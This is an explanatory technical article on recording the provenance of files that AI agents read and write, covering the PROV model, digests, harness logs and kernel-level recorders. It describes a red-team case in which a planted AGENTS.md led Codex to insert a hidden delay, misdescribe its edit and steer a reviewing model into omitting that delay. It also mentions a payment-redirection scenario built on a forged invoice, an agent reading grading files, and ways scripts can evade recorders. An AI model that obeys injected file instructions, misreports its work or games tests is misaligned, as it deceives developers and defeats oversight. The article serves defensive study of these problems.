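# Provenance tracking for files in AI agent workflows

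## What a file's history can tell an agent

Provenance is the history of a file or piece of data: what created it, what it was made from and what has changed it since. Provenance-tracking software stores this history in a provenance record that people and programs can check before relying on the file. Archivists and scientists kept such records long before AI. The records now have a further use because AI agents act on what they read in files written by websites, scripts, people and other agents.

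An agent here is an AI model that takes actions through tools, which are functions it can request, for example to read a file, run a command or send a payment. Granados (2026) observes in *MCP 2026 changes the rules* that without tools, a model can only suggest steps, and the user has to carry them out one by one. The model produces only text, so other software, called the harness, has to execute each request. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the harness as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results.

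Many harnesses reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Before MCP, connecting M applications to N tools could take up to M × N separate integrations, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). With MCP, any compliant application can discover and call whatever a compliant server offers. The protocol's maintainers put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

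### An instruction file from the wrong source

Coding agents often look for an instruction file in the project they are working on. OpenAI's Codex and similar products use AGENTS.md, which holds the project's conventions and directions. By design, Codex treats the file's contents as trusted context. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes what happened when something other than the developer wrote that file.

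The company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, set up a small program that depended on a software library the team had written. A developer then asked Codex, which had no internet access, to change the program's greeting. During the build, the library's code ran, as any dependency's code may, and wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project. Codex found the file and followed its instructions. It left the greeting unchanged, added a five-minute pause to the program, and submitted the result with a description of the edit the developer had requested. It also added a code comment addressed to the AI model that summarizes changes for human reviewers, and the summary left out the pause.

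The red team reported this to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. On August 19, OpenAI concluded that the attack does not significantly raise risk beyond what a compromised dependency can already do, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls that a fair assessment, since the attacker must already be able to run code in the project. Underhill (2026) reported in *Black Hat 2026* that OpenAI split up the workflow stages in its own repository and documented AGENTS.md as an untrusted input a year later, after separate research by Novee.

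OpenAI's argument is sound about the attacker's power, since a malicious library could have delayed the program without an agent's help. But the instruction file changes who appears to be responsible. Codex added the pause to the source code, so a reviewer who checks only what last modified that code will find a trusted tool. To find the library, the reviewer must also check the file that Codex read before making the edit.

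Several facts about AGENTS.md would have helped there. A dependency's process created the file during the build, after the developer had set up the project. Nobody had added it to version control, the system that stores a project's agreed history. Someone reading only the text would have seen a list of mandatory project rules and none of these facts. A harness with access to them could have used a gate (a check outside the model that allows or refuses an action) to refuse to load the file or to ask the developer first. NVIDIA recommends integrity controls on such files and alerts for unexpected modifications, and both need some record of what the files were supposed to be.

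Instruction files are an attractive target outside this test too. Li and colleagues studied Agent Skills, packages of written instructions and optional scripts that an agent loads when they seem relevant to a task. The format has no boundary between data and instructions, and once a user has approved a Skill, the agent treats its text as coming from the operator. In February 2026, attackers compromised at least 1,184 Skills in one large marketplace to steal credentials.

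### An example: paying an invoice

The AGENTS.md case involved one agent and one bad file. Longer chains make it harder to see where anything came from. Take a company that pays its suppliers with the help of three agents:

- The first agent finds an invoice on the web and saves it as invoice.pdf.
- A script, meaning an ordinary program with no AI model in it, extracts the supplier's name and bank account number into payee.csv.
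- The second agent combines payee.csv with ledger.csv, where the finance staff record what the company owes to whom, and writes payments.csv.
- The third agent reads payments.csv and calls a payment tool, which moves the money.

The third agent gets only a table of names, account numbers and amounts. The amounts come from the company's own staff and the account numbers from the web, but the two columns look equally trustworthy. An attacker who gets the first agent to read a forged invoice can therefore redirect a payment without accessing the ledger.

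### The PROV model

A standard vocabulary for describing such chains has existed since 2013, when the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the body that develops web standards, adopted the PROV data model. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, build it from three types of thing:

- An **entity** is anything with some fixed aspects whose history one wants to describe. In the payment example the files are entities.
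- An **activity** is something that happens over a period of time and acts on entities, such as downloading, extracting or combining.
- An **agent** is whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. This is broader than "AI agent": the finance staff and the running script count too.

Relations connect activities and entities. An activity *used* an entity if it began to make use of it, and an entity *was generated by* an activity if that activity finished producing it. In PROV's text notation, `used(combine, payee.csv)` and `wasGeneratedBy(payments.csv, combine)` record what the second agent did. Both relations are tied to moments in time, which can rule out some influences. If the second agent opened a file only after it had finished writing payments.csv, that file cannot have affected payments.csv in that step.

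The payment example then comes down to four activities:

| Activity | PROV agent responsible | Used | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download | First AI agent | An invoice at a web address | invoice.pdf |
| Extract | Script | invoice.pdf | payee.csv |
| Combine | Second AI agent | payee.csv and ledger.csv | payments.csv |
| Pay | Third AI agent | payments.csv | A payment order |

This history forms a graph with a node for every entity and activity, and arrows that point back in time. One arrow leads from the payment order to "pay", the activity that generated it, and another leads from "pay" to payments.csv, the file it used. The path continues to "combine", where it splits in two. One branch goes to ledger.csv and then to the finance staff, because PROV can also attribute an entity directly to an agent. The other goes through payee.csv, "extract", invoice.pdf and "download" to a web address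 that nobody in the company controls. A program can follow these arrows without any code specific to invoices.

The third relation, *was derived from*, is stronger and harder to establish. It holds when one entity affected the making of another. In Moreau and Missier's example, a painter mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity of painting used the paint, but the picture does not derive from it. Similarly, the second agent might open an old supplier list and then ignore it. The record would correctly show that the agent used the list, but payments.csv would not derive from it. PROV requires a chain of use and generation for any derivation, but that chain is not enough to establish one, and PROV does not specify how to decide. A programmer can read the script's code to see which parts of invoice.pdf end up in payee.csv, but a language model has no comparable code to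 read.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of model to AI agents and adds one more distinction, separating the evidence that supports an outcome from what happened and what influenced the outcome. A tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. In the payment example, the graph would show that the forged invoice caused the payment, but the invoice would still be no evidence that the company owes money to that account.

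In PROV, one artifact may correspond to several entities. Moreau and Missier give the example of a car, which is one entity in Boston and another after someone drives it to Cambridge. Likewise, the versions of payments.csv before and after a correction are two entities with the same name, so a record that identifies files only by name doesn't distinguish them. PROV also treats a set of provenance statements, called a bundle, as an entity with its own history, which can include who wrote theRECORD and when. This history matters because a program that can alter a file may also be able to alter the record about it. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found little reporting of records protected against tampering.

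### Digests and signatures

To tell two versions of payments.csv apart, an agent needs an identifier that depends on the file's contents. A digest is one such identifier, a short code computed from the file's bytes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit digest for a file of any size, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one digit of an account number produces a very different digest, and no one knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. A provenance record that contains the digest of payments.csv therefore identifies one exact version, even if the file is later renamed.

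Anyone can compute a digest, however, so an attacker can replace both the file and the stored digest, and the two will still match. A digital signature addresses this with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to compute a code from the file, in practice from its digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check that code. If the file changes, the check fails, and without the private key nobody can produce a new signature that passes. RAND's *Data Provenance* describes the usual practice of using hash values (another name for digests) to verify integrity and signatures to authenticate the source. A signer can also sign a statement about how a file was made, and the signed statement is called an attestation.

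A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed the file's bytes. The signer may not have written, read or checked the file, and may have stolen the key.

### Four separate questions

A file that has passed one of these checks may still be unverified in other respects. One might want to know at least four things about it: whether the bytes are the same, who or what made them, whether that source is authorized for this use, and whether the content is true.

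A digest settles the first question, provided that the reference digest comes from a trustworthy source. Model Context Protocol's *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (2026) presents a draft extension for moving files between agents and servers. Under the draft, a server may send a SHA-256 digest with a download, and the receiving software must discard the file if the digest does not match. The post warns that a server can supply a harmful file together with a matching digest. If the first agent downloads a forged invoice from a fraudulent site that also publishes the correct digest for it, the match shows that the file arrived intact, but not whether the supplier or a fraudster made it.

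Answering the second question requires a signature, or a record from an observer that saw the file being written. A name in a metadata field is weaker evidence. Every request in the current version of MCP, for instance, identifies the requesting software, but that software fills in the field itself. Suppose the supplier has signed the invoice, the signature checks out, and the invoice contains a line telling the company's agents to skip the usual approval for large payments. The supplier really wrote that line and is entitled to bill the company, but it has no say over how the company approves payments. Similarly, in the AGENTS.md case, even if a flawless record had identified the library as the author, somebody would still have had to decide that libraries may not give instructions to the agent.

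Authorization is therefore a matter of policy, and it depends on both the source of the data and its intended use. An agent cannot tell by inspecting invoice.pdf which of its contents the company is prepared to act on, so someone has to write that down. A rule might allow a web document to supply an invoice number but require bank account numbers to come from a list that the finance staff maintain. An agent can apply such a rule only if a provenance record shows where the account number came from.

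A file's history can't establish that its contents are true. Suppose a member of the finance staff means to enter a debt of $4,500 in ledger.csv but types $5,400. The digest matches, the record correctly names the staff member, and the policy allows finance staff to set amounts, but the company will still overpay by $900. Conversely, an untrusted web page may show the supplier's correct account number. A file's history can help an agent judge how likely an error is, and PROV is meant to support such judgments of reliability, but somebody would have to compare the ledger with the purchase order or the goods that arrived to catch the $900 error.

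## Recording file changes from the agent's harness

The harness is a natural place to record where files come from, because every tool call passes through it. It already has each tool's name, inputs and output, and only needs to save them.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorder that works this way. The recorder is part of an AI assistant of the same name, which helps scientists with their research and is free to use, with public source code. BYOK stands for "bring your own keys". The assistant runs on the user's own computer with a model the user chooses, and keeps each project in an ordinary folder. In its developers' earlier benchmark of nine leading models, the most common failure was overclaiming, which AI judges found in 31.4% of assessments. An agent that overclaims in its report may also do so when it describes how it worked, so the developers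 wanted a record that did not depend on the agent's own account.

### One line for each tool call

Every tool call adds one line to a plain-text log inside the project folder. The line contains:

- the tool and its inputs
- the time of the call
- the run it belonged to and the model in use
- the files in the working folder that the step read and wrote, with a SHA-256 digest of each

The application adds lines to the log but never changes existing ones. If an agent produces payee.csv twice, the log will have two lines with the same file name and different digests. A user can then look up which step made the version now on disk.

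The application compiles this log from the same stream of events that updates the user's screen, and the agent has no tool that writes to it. Brueckner and colleagues reason that people use the log to check the model, so letting the model write to it would defeat the log's purpose. The agent records its hypotheses, methods and decisions in a lab notebook, which the application keeps separate.

This protection is limited because the agent can run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, with all of the user's permissions. The log is a text file in a folder that those commands can reach, so a command could edit it unless something else prevents that. The paper's title calls the notebook "hash-chained", meaning that each entry includes a digest of the previous one so that later edits become visible. But the paper does not explain how such a chain works in its system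 or apply one to the provenance log. The missing tool keeps an agent from writing false lines in the normal course of its work, but it would not stop an agent that is following instructions in a malicious document to hide what it did.

### What a shell command changed

Tools for reading, writing and editing take a file's name as an input, so the harness can link the step to the file directly. K-Dense labels such a link *observed*. Shell commands are harder. Suppose the first agent in the payment example starts the extraction script with this command:

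`python extract.py invoice.pdf payee.csv`

The harness passes this command to the operating system and gets back whatever the script prints. The script could ignore invoice.pdf, read an old settings file or write a second output, even though its arguments suggest that it reads one file and writes the other. A recorder still has to cover such commands, because agents make most real scientific outputs by running scripts.

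K-Dense therefore compares the working folder before and after the command. If a file is new or has a different size or modification time, the recorder treats it as changed, computes its digest and links it to the step. This works for any program in any language and requires no changes to the program.

The log line for the extraction might look like this. The field names are illustrative, the digests are shortened, and the real log would keep everything on one line:

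```json
{
  "time": "2026-12-01T09:14:01Z",
  "run": "run-118",
  "model": "example-model",
  "tool": "shell",
  "input": "python extract.py invoice.pdf payee.csv",
  "read": [
    {"file": "invoice.pdf", "sha256": "5b1e...c07a", "link": "declared"}
  ],
  "wrote": [
    {"file": "payee.csv", "sha256": "e94d...21f8", "link": "observed"}
  ]
}
```

The two links have different labels because a folder comparison shows what a command wrote but not what it read. Reading invoice.pdf does not change its size or modification time, so the read link exists only because the agent stated that the script used the invoice. K-Dense labels a link *declared* when its only evidence is the model's statement, and never upgrades it. This link matters most for the payment because the path from the account number back to an unknown website runs through invoice.pdf, and the recorder has not confirmed that step.

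Folder comparison would have been more useful in NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test, where a software library planted an instruction file during a build. If the harness had run the build as a tool call, the comparison would have found a new AGENTS.md and linked it to the build command. That is enough for a gate to refuse to load the file. The record still wouldn't show that the library wrote it, because the harness treats the whole build as one step. A recorder has to watch the operating system to tell which program inside a command wrote a file.

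A comparison also shows only the net result. If a script creates a temporary file and deletes it, the two listings are the same. If it writes one account number and then replaces it with another, only the second remains. Changes outside the working folder don't appear.

### When two commands overlap

K-Dense lets a user run up to ten chats on the same folder at once, and it makes its comparisons in the background. Two commands can therefore finish before the recorder has looked at the effects of either:

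| Time | Chat A | Chat B | Recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:14:00 | | | Lists the folder |
| 9:14:01 | Starts extract.py | Starts update.py | |
| 9:14:03 | Finishes | | |
| 9:14:04 | | Finishes | |
| 9:14:05 | | | Lists the folder again and finds that payee.csv and suppliers.csv have changed |

Two files have now changed, and either of two commands could have written one or both of them, though a person might guess the right pairing from the file names. K-Dense labels these links *inferred*. A gate for payments could accept observed links and send inferred ones to a person, or the company could avoid the problem by giving each agent its own folder.

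The "observed" label has a weakness here too. K-Dense downgrades a link when a neighboring step might explain the change, but some changes don't come from any step. If someone in finance saves ledger.csv by hand while the extraction script is running, the comparison will show that the file changed while one command was running. The recorder would presumably link the change to that command and label the link "observed".

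Delegated work has a different timing problem. K-Dense's agent can hand tasks to "specialists", helper agents with their own instructions. The application reconstructs their steps afterward from their own records and computes digests when it collects the files. Suppose a specialist writes payments.csv at 10:00, another program alters it at 10:05, and the application collects it at 10:10. The digest will describe the altered file. If the file still matches that digest an hour later, it hasn't changed since 10:10, but the match doesn't show whether it changed before then. A mismatch proves that the file has changed since it was collected. The collection also goes only one level deep, so if a specialist delegates part of its task, that part never reaches the main record.

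### Gaps with and without a warning

The recorder has several fixed limits, partly because digests of very large files take time. When a step exceeds one, the log reports it:

| Limit | What the recorder does beyond it |
|---|---|
| 20,000 files per comparison | Marks the step as too large to compare fully |
| 512 MB for a file's digest | Keeps the size and modification time, and marks the file as having no digest |
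| 200 file links per step | Drops the extra links and reports how many it dropped |
| 4 KB of tool inputs per step | Stores a shortened preview |

It also marks a step if the comparison failed or if there was no earlier listing to compare against. These warnings are important for security because a command that writes several hundred files could push payee.csv off the list of links, either by accident or because an attacker designed it to. The log would still record the number of missing links, so a gate could treat the step as incompletely recorded and not rely on it.

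The paper's limitations section also describes gaps that produce no warning. K-Dense first surveys the working folder. If a command starts and finishes before the survey is complete, its output can look like a file that was already there. The provenance log also does not yet cover heavy computations that the application can send to rented cloud machines.

In the payment example, the most worrying gap is that the recorder can miss a rewrite of payee.csv. It detects a change only if a file's size or modification time differs. Replacing one digit of an account number leaves the size the same, and a program can set the modification time back to its old value. A new digest would reveal the edit, but the recorder computes one only for files that already appear to have changed. Someone who computed the digest later would find that it no longer matched the log, but wouldn't know which step had changed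 the file.

Even a line with no gaps may not be enough to repeat the work. The log doesn't record the versions of Python and its libraries, or the random seeds, which are the starting numbers that make a program's random choices repeatable. Another version of the PDF-reading library might extract different text from the same invoice. Brueckner and colleagues put this omission first on their list of remaining work.

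They also compared K-Dense BYOK with two commercial platforms, Claude Science and Biomni Lab, on twenty research prompts. Their product scored highest for both scientific quality and research execution, which includes how well others could reproduce the work. But they state that the evaluation did not measure the provenance log. A judge model scored the files that each platform delivered, and K-Dense earned credit for descriptions of the software environment that the agent had written itself. They also tested a build sixteen releases older than the version in the paper. The comparison therefore doesn't show how often the recorder misses a change or links it to the wrong step. To find out, someone could run scripts with known effects, some simultaneously, and count the errors in the log.

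### Adding recording code to tools and model calls

K-Dense's log lines show what the agent did, but not the text the model had been given at that point. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji et al., 2025) records that text in the same graph as the rest of the work. It extends the PROV model with types for AI agents, tool executions, model calls, prompts and responses.

To capture these, a developer adds a decorator to the tool's code and a wrapper around the model. A decorator is a line above a Python function that makes extra code run whenever the function does. This one saves the tool's inputs and outputs and links them to the agent. The wrapper saves each prompt and response, along with the model's name, provider and settings. When a tool relies on a model's response, the software links the tool execution to the model call with PROV's *was informed by* relation.

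The intended use is on a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. While the machine prints, a physics simulation predicts the effects of different settings for the next layer, another program scores them, and an agent prompts GPT-4o to choose. Each choice feeds into the next, so a mistake in an early layer can spread through the whole part. If the decision for layer 2 looks strange, an engineer can retrieve the exact prompt and response behind it. The engineer can also use the graph to trace the decision back to the sensor data and forward to the later layers it affected.

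The preliminary evaluation demonstrated five kinds of query on a workflow that imitates the printing system, which was still under development. It did not measure whether the records were complete.

The method can omit a lot of information about files. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) includes a sample record from the same software, for a chemistry task that ran for about 57 milliseconds. The "used" field lists the input values, which are molecular fragments and energies, and the "generated" field lists the output values, which are a chemical bond and the energy needed to break it. The record also names a folder, bde_calc, but lists no files in it.

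The same could happen with payments. If the second agent's tool takes "payee.csv" as an input, the decorator saves that name, which does not identify a version of the file. If the tool also opens ledger.csv through a path in its own code, the ledger may not appear in the record. The software offers passive adapters that monitor file systems and databases, and these could record some of what the decorator misses, but someone has to set them up. Someone also has to decorate every tool, because a tool without the decorator runs normally but leaves no tool record.

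Brueckner and colleagues point out that PROV-AGENT records from inside the agent's own program, whereas their system keeps the record outside the agent's control. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because the background program that writes K-Dense's log also runs the agent. In both systems ordinary software makes the record, so the model can't skip it by not mentioning something. The Oak Ridge software holds its messages in memory and sends them in batches, so a crash could lose the most recent ones. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) instead has the system save each intended action before attempting it and mark unclear outcomes as unknown.

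### Asking the model for its sources

The easiest method is to have the agent list the sources of every file it writes, which requires no changes to the tools. The agent can also supply details that the other methods miss, such as which of three open files an account number came from.

The list is also model output, so it can be wrong. In NVIDIA's test, for example, Codex gave a false description of its own edit. Wang and colleagues note that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. They apply the same caution to a model's written reasoning, which is text the model produced, not a measurement of the computation behind its answer.

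Such statements are still worth saving if the record labels them as declared, because the harness can check some of them. Suppose the second agent states that it took the account numbers from suppliers.csv. If a complete log shows that the agent never had access to that file's contents, the statement is false. If the log shows that the agent opened the file, the statement might be true, but the agent may also have opened payee.csv and copied the numbers from there.

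### What each kind of link is worth

K-Dense's three labels describe links between steps and files. Wang and colleagues propose a broader classification, which also covers links between sources and claims. They sort links by origin, meaning how each one got into the record:

| Origin | How the link arises | Example | Value as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumented | The harness records it during the run | The second agent opened payee.csv | Strong evidence of what happened if the log is intact, but not of influence |
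| Inferred | A person or a model judges it afterwards, sometimes by rerunning the step | Without payee.csv, the agent would have written a different account number | As good as the test or the judge |
| Declared | The agent reports it | The agent states that it used payee.csv | Weakest, and needs checking against something else |
| Derived | A program computes it from other links | Content from invoice.pdf could have reached payments.csv | Shows a possible path, and depends on every link along it |

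"Inferred" means something different in the survey than in K-Dense's log. In the log, it means the recorder cannot determine which of two commands changed a file. In the survey, it means someone has made a judgment that no log could contain, such as whether a source changed a decision or whether an invoice justifies a payment.

Instrumented links have the same limit as PROV's *used* relation. If the harness gives a model ten search results and only one affects the answer, the log still lists all ten. The log over-approximates influence because it includes every result that might have affected the answer. This can be acceptable for a cautious gate, which might block a payment if any of the ten came from an untrusted site, but it is a poor basis for blaming a particular result.

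More detailed logging doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues advise developers of auditable agents to keep logging at the level of individual steps, and to spend the rest of the budget on ways to replay a step and on consistent rules for human judgments. Even a log of every word the second agent produced would not show whether the account number came from payee.csv or an old supplier list. Rerunning the step without payee.csv might, but one rerun may not be enough because a model's output can vary between runs. The harness does have a direct record of the cause when its own code starts a step in response to an event, such as retrying a failed download.

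## Recording file changes from the operating system

A single shell command can start dozens of programs, and K-Dense's folder comparison can't show which of them wrote a file or what any of them read.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a helper script that reads a user's private keys and uploads them. The agent's log contains a single command and doesn't list the files the script opened, the computers it contacted or the programs it started. Even if the log includes the script's text because the agent wrote it, someone would have to work out from the code what the script did on that run.

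An agent can also influence an unrelated program through a file. Suppose the company in the payment example runs an import program every night that loads payee.csv into its accounting system. No harness starts this program, so its reads don't appear in any harness log.

All of this activity passes through the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the disk, memory and network. To open a file, a process (a running program) has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. Agents, scripts and nightly jobs all make the same kind of request, so a recorder in the kernel can cover all of them without any changes to their code.

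AgentSpy runs an agent in an isolated virtual machine and records the system calls and network traffic of the agent and every process it starts. Bühler and colleagues used it to record Codex attempting each of 77 tasks three times. Among the tasks where every run passed the benchmark's tests, the agent had read the grading files in 7% of cases. The tests could not reveal this because they check only the result.

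In NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test, such a record would have identified the process that wrote the instruction file during the build, but it might not have identified the library. If the build tool had loaded the library's code into its own process, the kernel would have attributed the write to the build tool.

### Whole-system provenance

Researchers modified operating system kernels to record file histories long before AI agents existed. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) describes a version of Linux that intercepts system calls and stores the history of every file. In the paper's example, the command `sort a > b` sorts the lines of file `a` and writes them to file `b`. When the process reads `a`, the kernel adds `a` to the process's history. When the process writes `b`, the kernel copies that history to `b`, along with the command line and the versions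 of the software involved.

The kernel doesn't follow data inside a process, so it has to treat everything the process has read as a possible source of what the process writes. In early use, the history of a sorted file unexpectedly included `mount`, a program for attaching disks. A standard Linux library had read a list of attached disks in the background, and `mount` had written that list. The record was correct, but `mount` had no effect on the order of the lines.

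Recording system calls misses some activity, because the kernel also acts on its own, for example when it starts the interpreter for a script. *Hi-Fi* (Pohly, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2012) instead uses Linux Security Modules, a set of points in the kernel where a security program can inspect each access to a file, process or connection. It records from early startup until shutdown. Its records stay accurate even if an attacker controls every ordinary program on the machine, but an attacker who controls the kernel can interfere with them.

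In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, Bates, Tian and colleagues added more than 170 recording points to the kernel. Each comes directly after a permission check, so the record contains only accesses that the kernel has authorized. If the recorder fails to produce an entry, the kernel refuses the access. They used the records in a file-transfer program that blocks any file derived from a sensitive one, even through several intermediate files.

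None of these recorders came into wide use, partly because they were hard to maintain. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) counted how many existing kernel files each system changed. The last version of the 2006 system changed 87, Bates and colleagues' changed 74, and nobody moved either to a newer kernel. Pasquier and colleagues' own recorder, CamFlow, changed 9, and they kept it working across several kernel versions with a few hours of effort. CamFlow can also attach a label to a file and pass it on to everything that receives information from that file. Older recorders, including early versions of CamFlow, wrote a log of events that other software later assembled into a graph. *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018) describes an extension that builds the graph inside the kernel, so programs can analyze it while the system runs.

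### Agent-Warden's four rules

Newer recorders often use eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux kernel whenever a chosen event occurs, such as a process starting or writing to a file. According to *eBPF Documentation*, developers don't have to change the kernel's code, and the kernel verifies that each program will finish and won't crash the system before running it.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use eBPF to follow an agent's influence through processes and files. Each process and file either has a mark or doesn't. At the start, only the agent's own process has one. Four rules then spread it:

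| Event | The mark passes from | To |
|---|---|---|
| A process starts another process | Parent process | Child process |
| A process writes to a file | Process | File |
| A process reads a file | File | Process |
| A process exits | Child process | Parent process |

Linux usually starts a command by copying the current process (a fork) and then replacing the program inside the copy. The copy inherits the mark and keeps it after the replacement. For reads and writes, Agent-Warden updates marks only after the kernel has transferred some data, so a failed attempt to open a file doesn't change any marks.

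The exit rule is needed because Agent-Warden doesn't track pipes, which are temporary channels between two processes. A shell script often reads a file by running a small program such as `cat` and receiving the text through a pipe. If `cat` reads a marked file, the exit rule marks the script when `cat` finishes. If the script saves the text before then, the new file could be unmarked.

Renaming a file needs no rule because Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the file's inode, the structure where Linux keeps information about the file. The file's name only points to the inode, so the mark stays when the name changes. The recorder logs the renaming separately. A program that copies a file reads one file and writes another, so the read and write rules carry the mark to the copy.

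There are two ways to store the marks:

- **Warden-Hash** keeps them in a table, where it looks up each process by its number. Linux reuses these numbers, so the recorder has to delete old entries promptly. Otherwise an unrelated process could get a dead process's number and its mark. This method suits older kernels that lack the feature that Warden-Local needs.
- **Warden-Local** attaches each mark to the kernel's own data about the process or file. When the kernel discards that data, the mark goes with it, and the recorder has nothing to clean up.

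With either method, Agent-Warden sends each event to an ordinary program outside the kernel, and that program assembles the graph. The process that caused the event doesn't have to wait for the graph to be assembled.

### Four entities, step by step

Cui and colleagues write the state of the system as a row of ones and zeros, τ, with a one for each marked entity. After each event, the new row is:

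τ_new = τ ∨ (τ ⊗ C)

Here C is a table with a row and a column for each entity. For an event that can pass on a mark, C contains a single 1, in the source's row and the destination's column. The symbol ⊗ is matrix multiplication with 1s and 0s, and ∨ puts a 1 wherever either side has a 1. So if the source has a mark, the destination gets one, and everything else stays the same.

Take four entities in this order: the first agent, its extraction script, the file the script writes, and the nightly import program. Many programs write to a temporary file and rename it when it is complete, so suppose that this script does too:

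| Event | Source and destination | Marks afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Start | None | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| The agent starts extract.py (fork) | Agent to script | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| The script writes payee.tmp | Script to file | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| The script renames it payee.csv | None | (1, 1, 1, 0) |
| The import program reads payee.csv | File to import program | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

For the write, C has its 1 in the second row and third column. Multiplying (1, 1, 0, 0) by C gives (0, 0, 1, 0), and combining the two vectors gives (1, 1, 1, 0). For the renaming, C contains only zeros, so nothing changes. The final read marks a program that the agent never started and that may run hours later.

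The order of events matters. If the import program had read payee.csv before the script wrote to it, the file would have had no mark to pass on, and the import program would have stayed at zero.

The formula never changes a one back to a zero, so if someone in finance replaces everything in payee.csv with a verified list, and their software writes to the same inode, the file stays marked. The 2006 system avoided this problem by starting a new version of a file's history whenever a program emptied the file before rewriting it.

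### A false link

After loading payee.csv, the import program writes the word "finished" to status.txt, whatever payee.csv contains. But the import program has a mark, so status.txt gets one too. A dashboard program then reads status.txt to show that the import is done, and every file the dashboard writes afterward also gets a mark.

Each recorded event happened, but no information from the agent reached status.txt. The kernel cannot distinguish a program that copies an account number from one that writes a constant. Pasquier and colleagues, writing about CamFlow, note that a system-level record shows every output as depending on all the inputs read so far. They suggest combining it with records from the application itself, which can show which inputs went into each output.

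The exit rule adds more false links, because a parent may not use what its child produced. Cui and colleagues also describe a case where the mark goes to the wrong parent. If a process outlives the one that started it, Linux assigns it a new parent, which may be systemd, the program that starts most background services. When the process exits, the mark can pass to systemd. If Agent-Warden treats systemd like any other process, every service systemd starts afterward will inherit the mark.

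A single mark also doesn't show where the account numbers in payments.csv came from, which matters most for the payment. All three agents have marks from the start, so the file gets one wherever the numbers came from. Pasquier and colleagues explain that recording where data has gone requires every flow out of the source, whereas recording where data came from requires every flow into the result. Passing labels forward works better for the first purpose. Agent-Warden's marks show which files an agent may have affected, but to decide whether to trust payments.csv, the company needs to know what affected that file, so it has to search the graph backward. Even then, the search could not reach the fraudulent website, because Agent-Warden doesn't yet record network connections.

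Starting the marks at invoice.pdf instead of at the agents would help somewhat. An unmarked payments.csv would then suggest that the invoice had not reached it, provided the recorder had missed nothing. But once the second agent had read payee.csv, everything it wrote would be marked, including amounts that came only from the ledger. Agent-Warden only records events, while *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels to block actions in the kernel.

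### The test against Langfuse

Cui and colleagues tested whether Agent-Warden could still track a file when a process outside the agent read it. An agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and ran another command to rename it. A monitoring script that the agent had not started then read the renamed file with `cat`.

They ran this 30 times with each storage method on both an AMD computer and an ARM computer. They inspected the graphs by hand, and all 120 contained the expected chain. In one workload, a background program read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still connected the read to that work. The recorder slowed a separate stress test by 0.2% to 3.5%.

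For comparison, Langfuse, which collects model calls and tool calls from inside an application, recorded the same workload. Its trace did not connect the program that wrote the file to the program that read it, because the monitoring script contained no Langfuse code and reading a file doesn't pass along a trace's identifier. Langfuse can connect separate programs if their developers add code that shares the identifier, so this result applies to workflows where one of the programs lacks that code.

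The scenario was scripted, and Cui and colleagues knew the expected graph in advance. The 120 successes are good evidence that the software applies its rules consistently, but not of how often it would miss a link or add a false one while an agent did real work on a busy machine. Both computers ran the same recent kernel version, so the test doesn't cover the older versions Warden-Hash is meant for.

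### What Agent-Warden misses

Some programs read and write files without the system calls that Agent-Warden monitors. One method is memory mapping, where the kernel makes a file's contents available as part of a program's memory, so the program can read or change the file by accessing that memory. Another is io_uring, a Linux interface that lets a program queue many file requests for the kernel to carry out. If the extraction script wrote its file either way, which a malicious script could do on purpose, the marks would stay at (1, 1, 0, 0), and the import program would read payee.csv without getting a mark.

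Hi-Fi can't observe individual accesses to a mapped file either, but it records the mapping and whether the program asked to read, write or both. Anyone using the record can then assume that every flow the mapping allowed took place. CamFlow makes a similar assumption. This avoids missing flows through mapped files but produces more false links.

Warden-Local's file marks also exist only in the computer's memory. A reboot erases them, and a severe memory shortage can too, because Linux then discards inodes it isn't using. The file itself stays on disk, so if a program later finds no mark on payee.csv, either the agent never touched the file or the mark was lost. Cui and colleagues suggest storing marks on disk in future, either with the file or in a separate database, which would take extra work on each update.

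Agent-Warden has no access to prompts or to the meaning of what an agent writes. An agent can produce the same system calls whether it changes an account number because the finance staff asked for it or because a forged invoice contained a hidden instruction.

### Connecting file events to model responses

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) finds that recorders at the edge of a system cover more of what happens, but commonly need extra context to connect it to what the agent was doing. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gets that context by also recording the agent's communication with its model.

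Agents normally encrypt this communication. AgentSight uses eBPF to attach probes to the functions that encrypt and decrypt it, in software libraries such as OpenSSL, and copies the readable text there. Other probes record when processes start, open files or connect to other computers. AgentSight then looks for three signs that a model response led to an event:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent's process.
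- **Timing:** the event follows the response within a short window, which Zheng and colleagues set at 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Matching text:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

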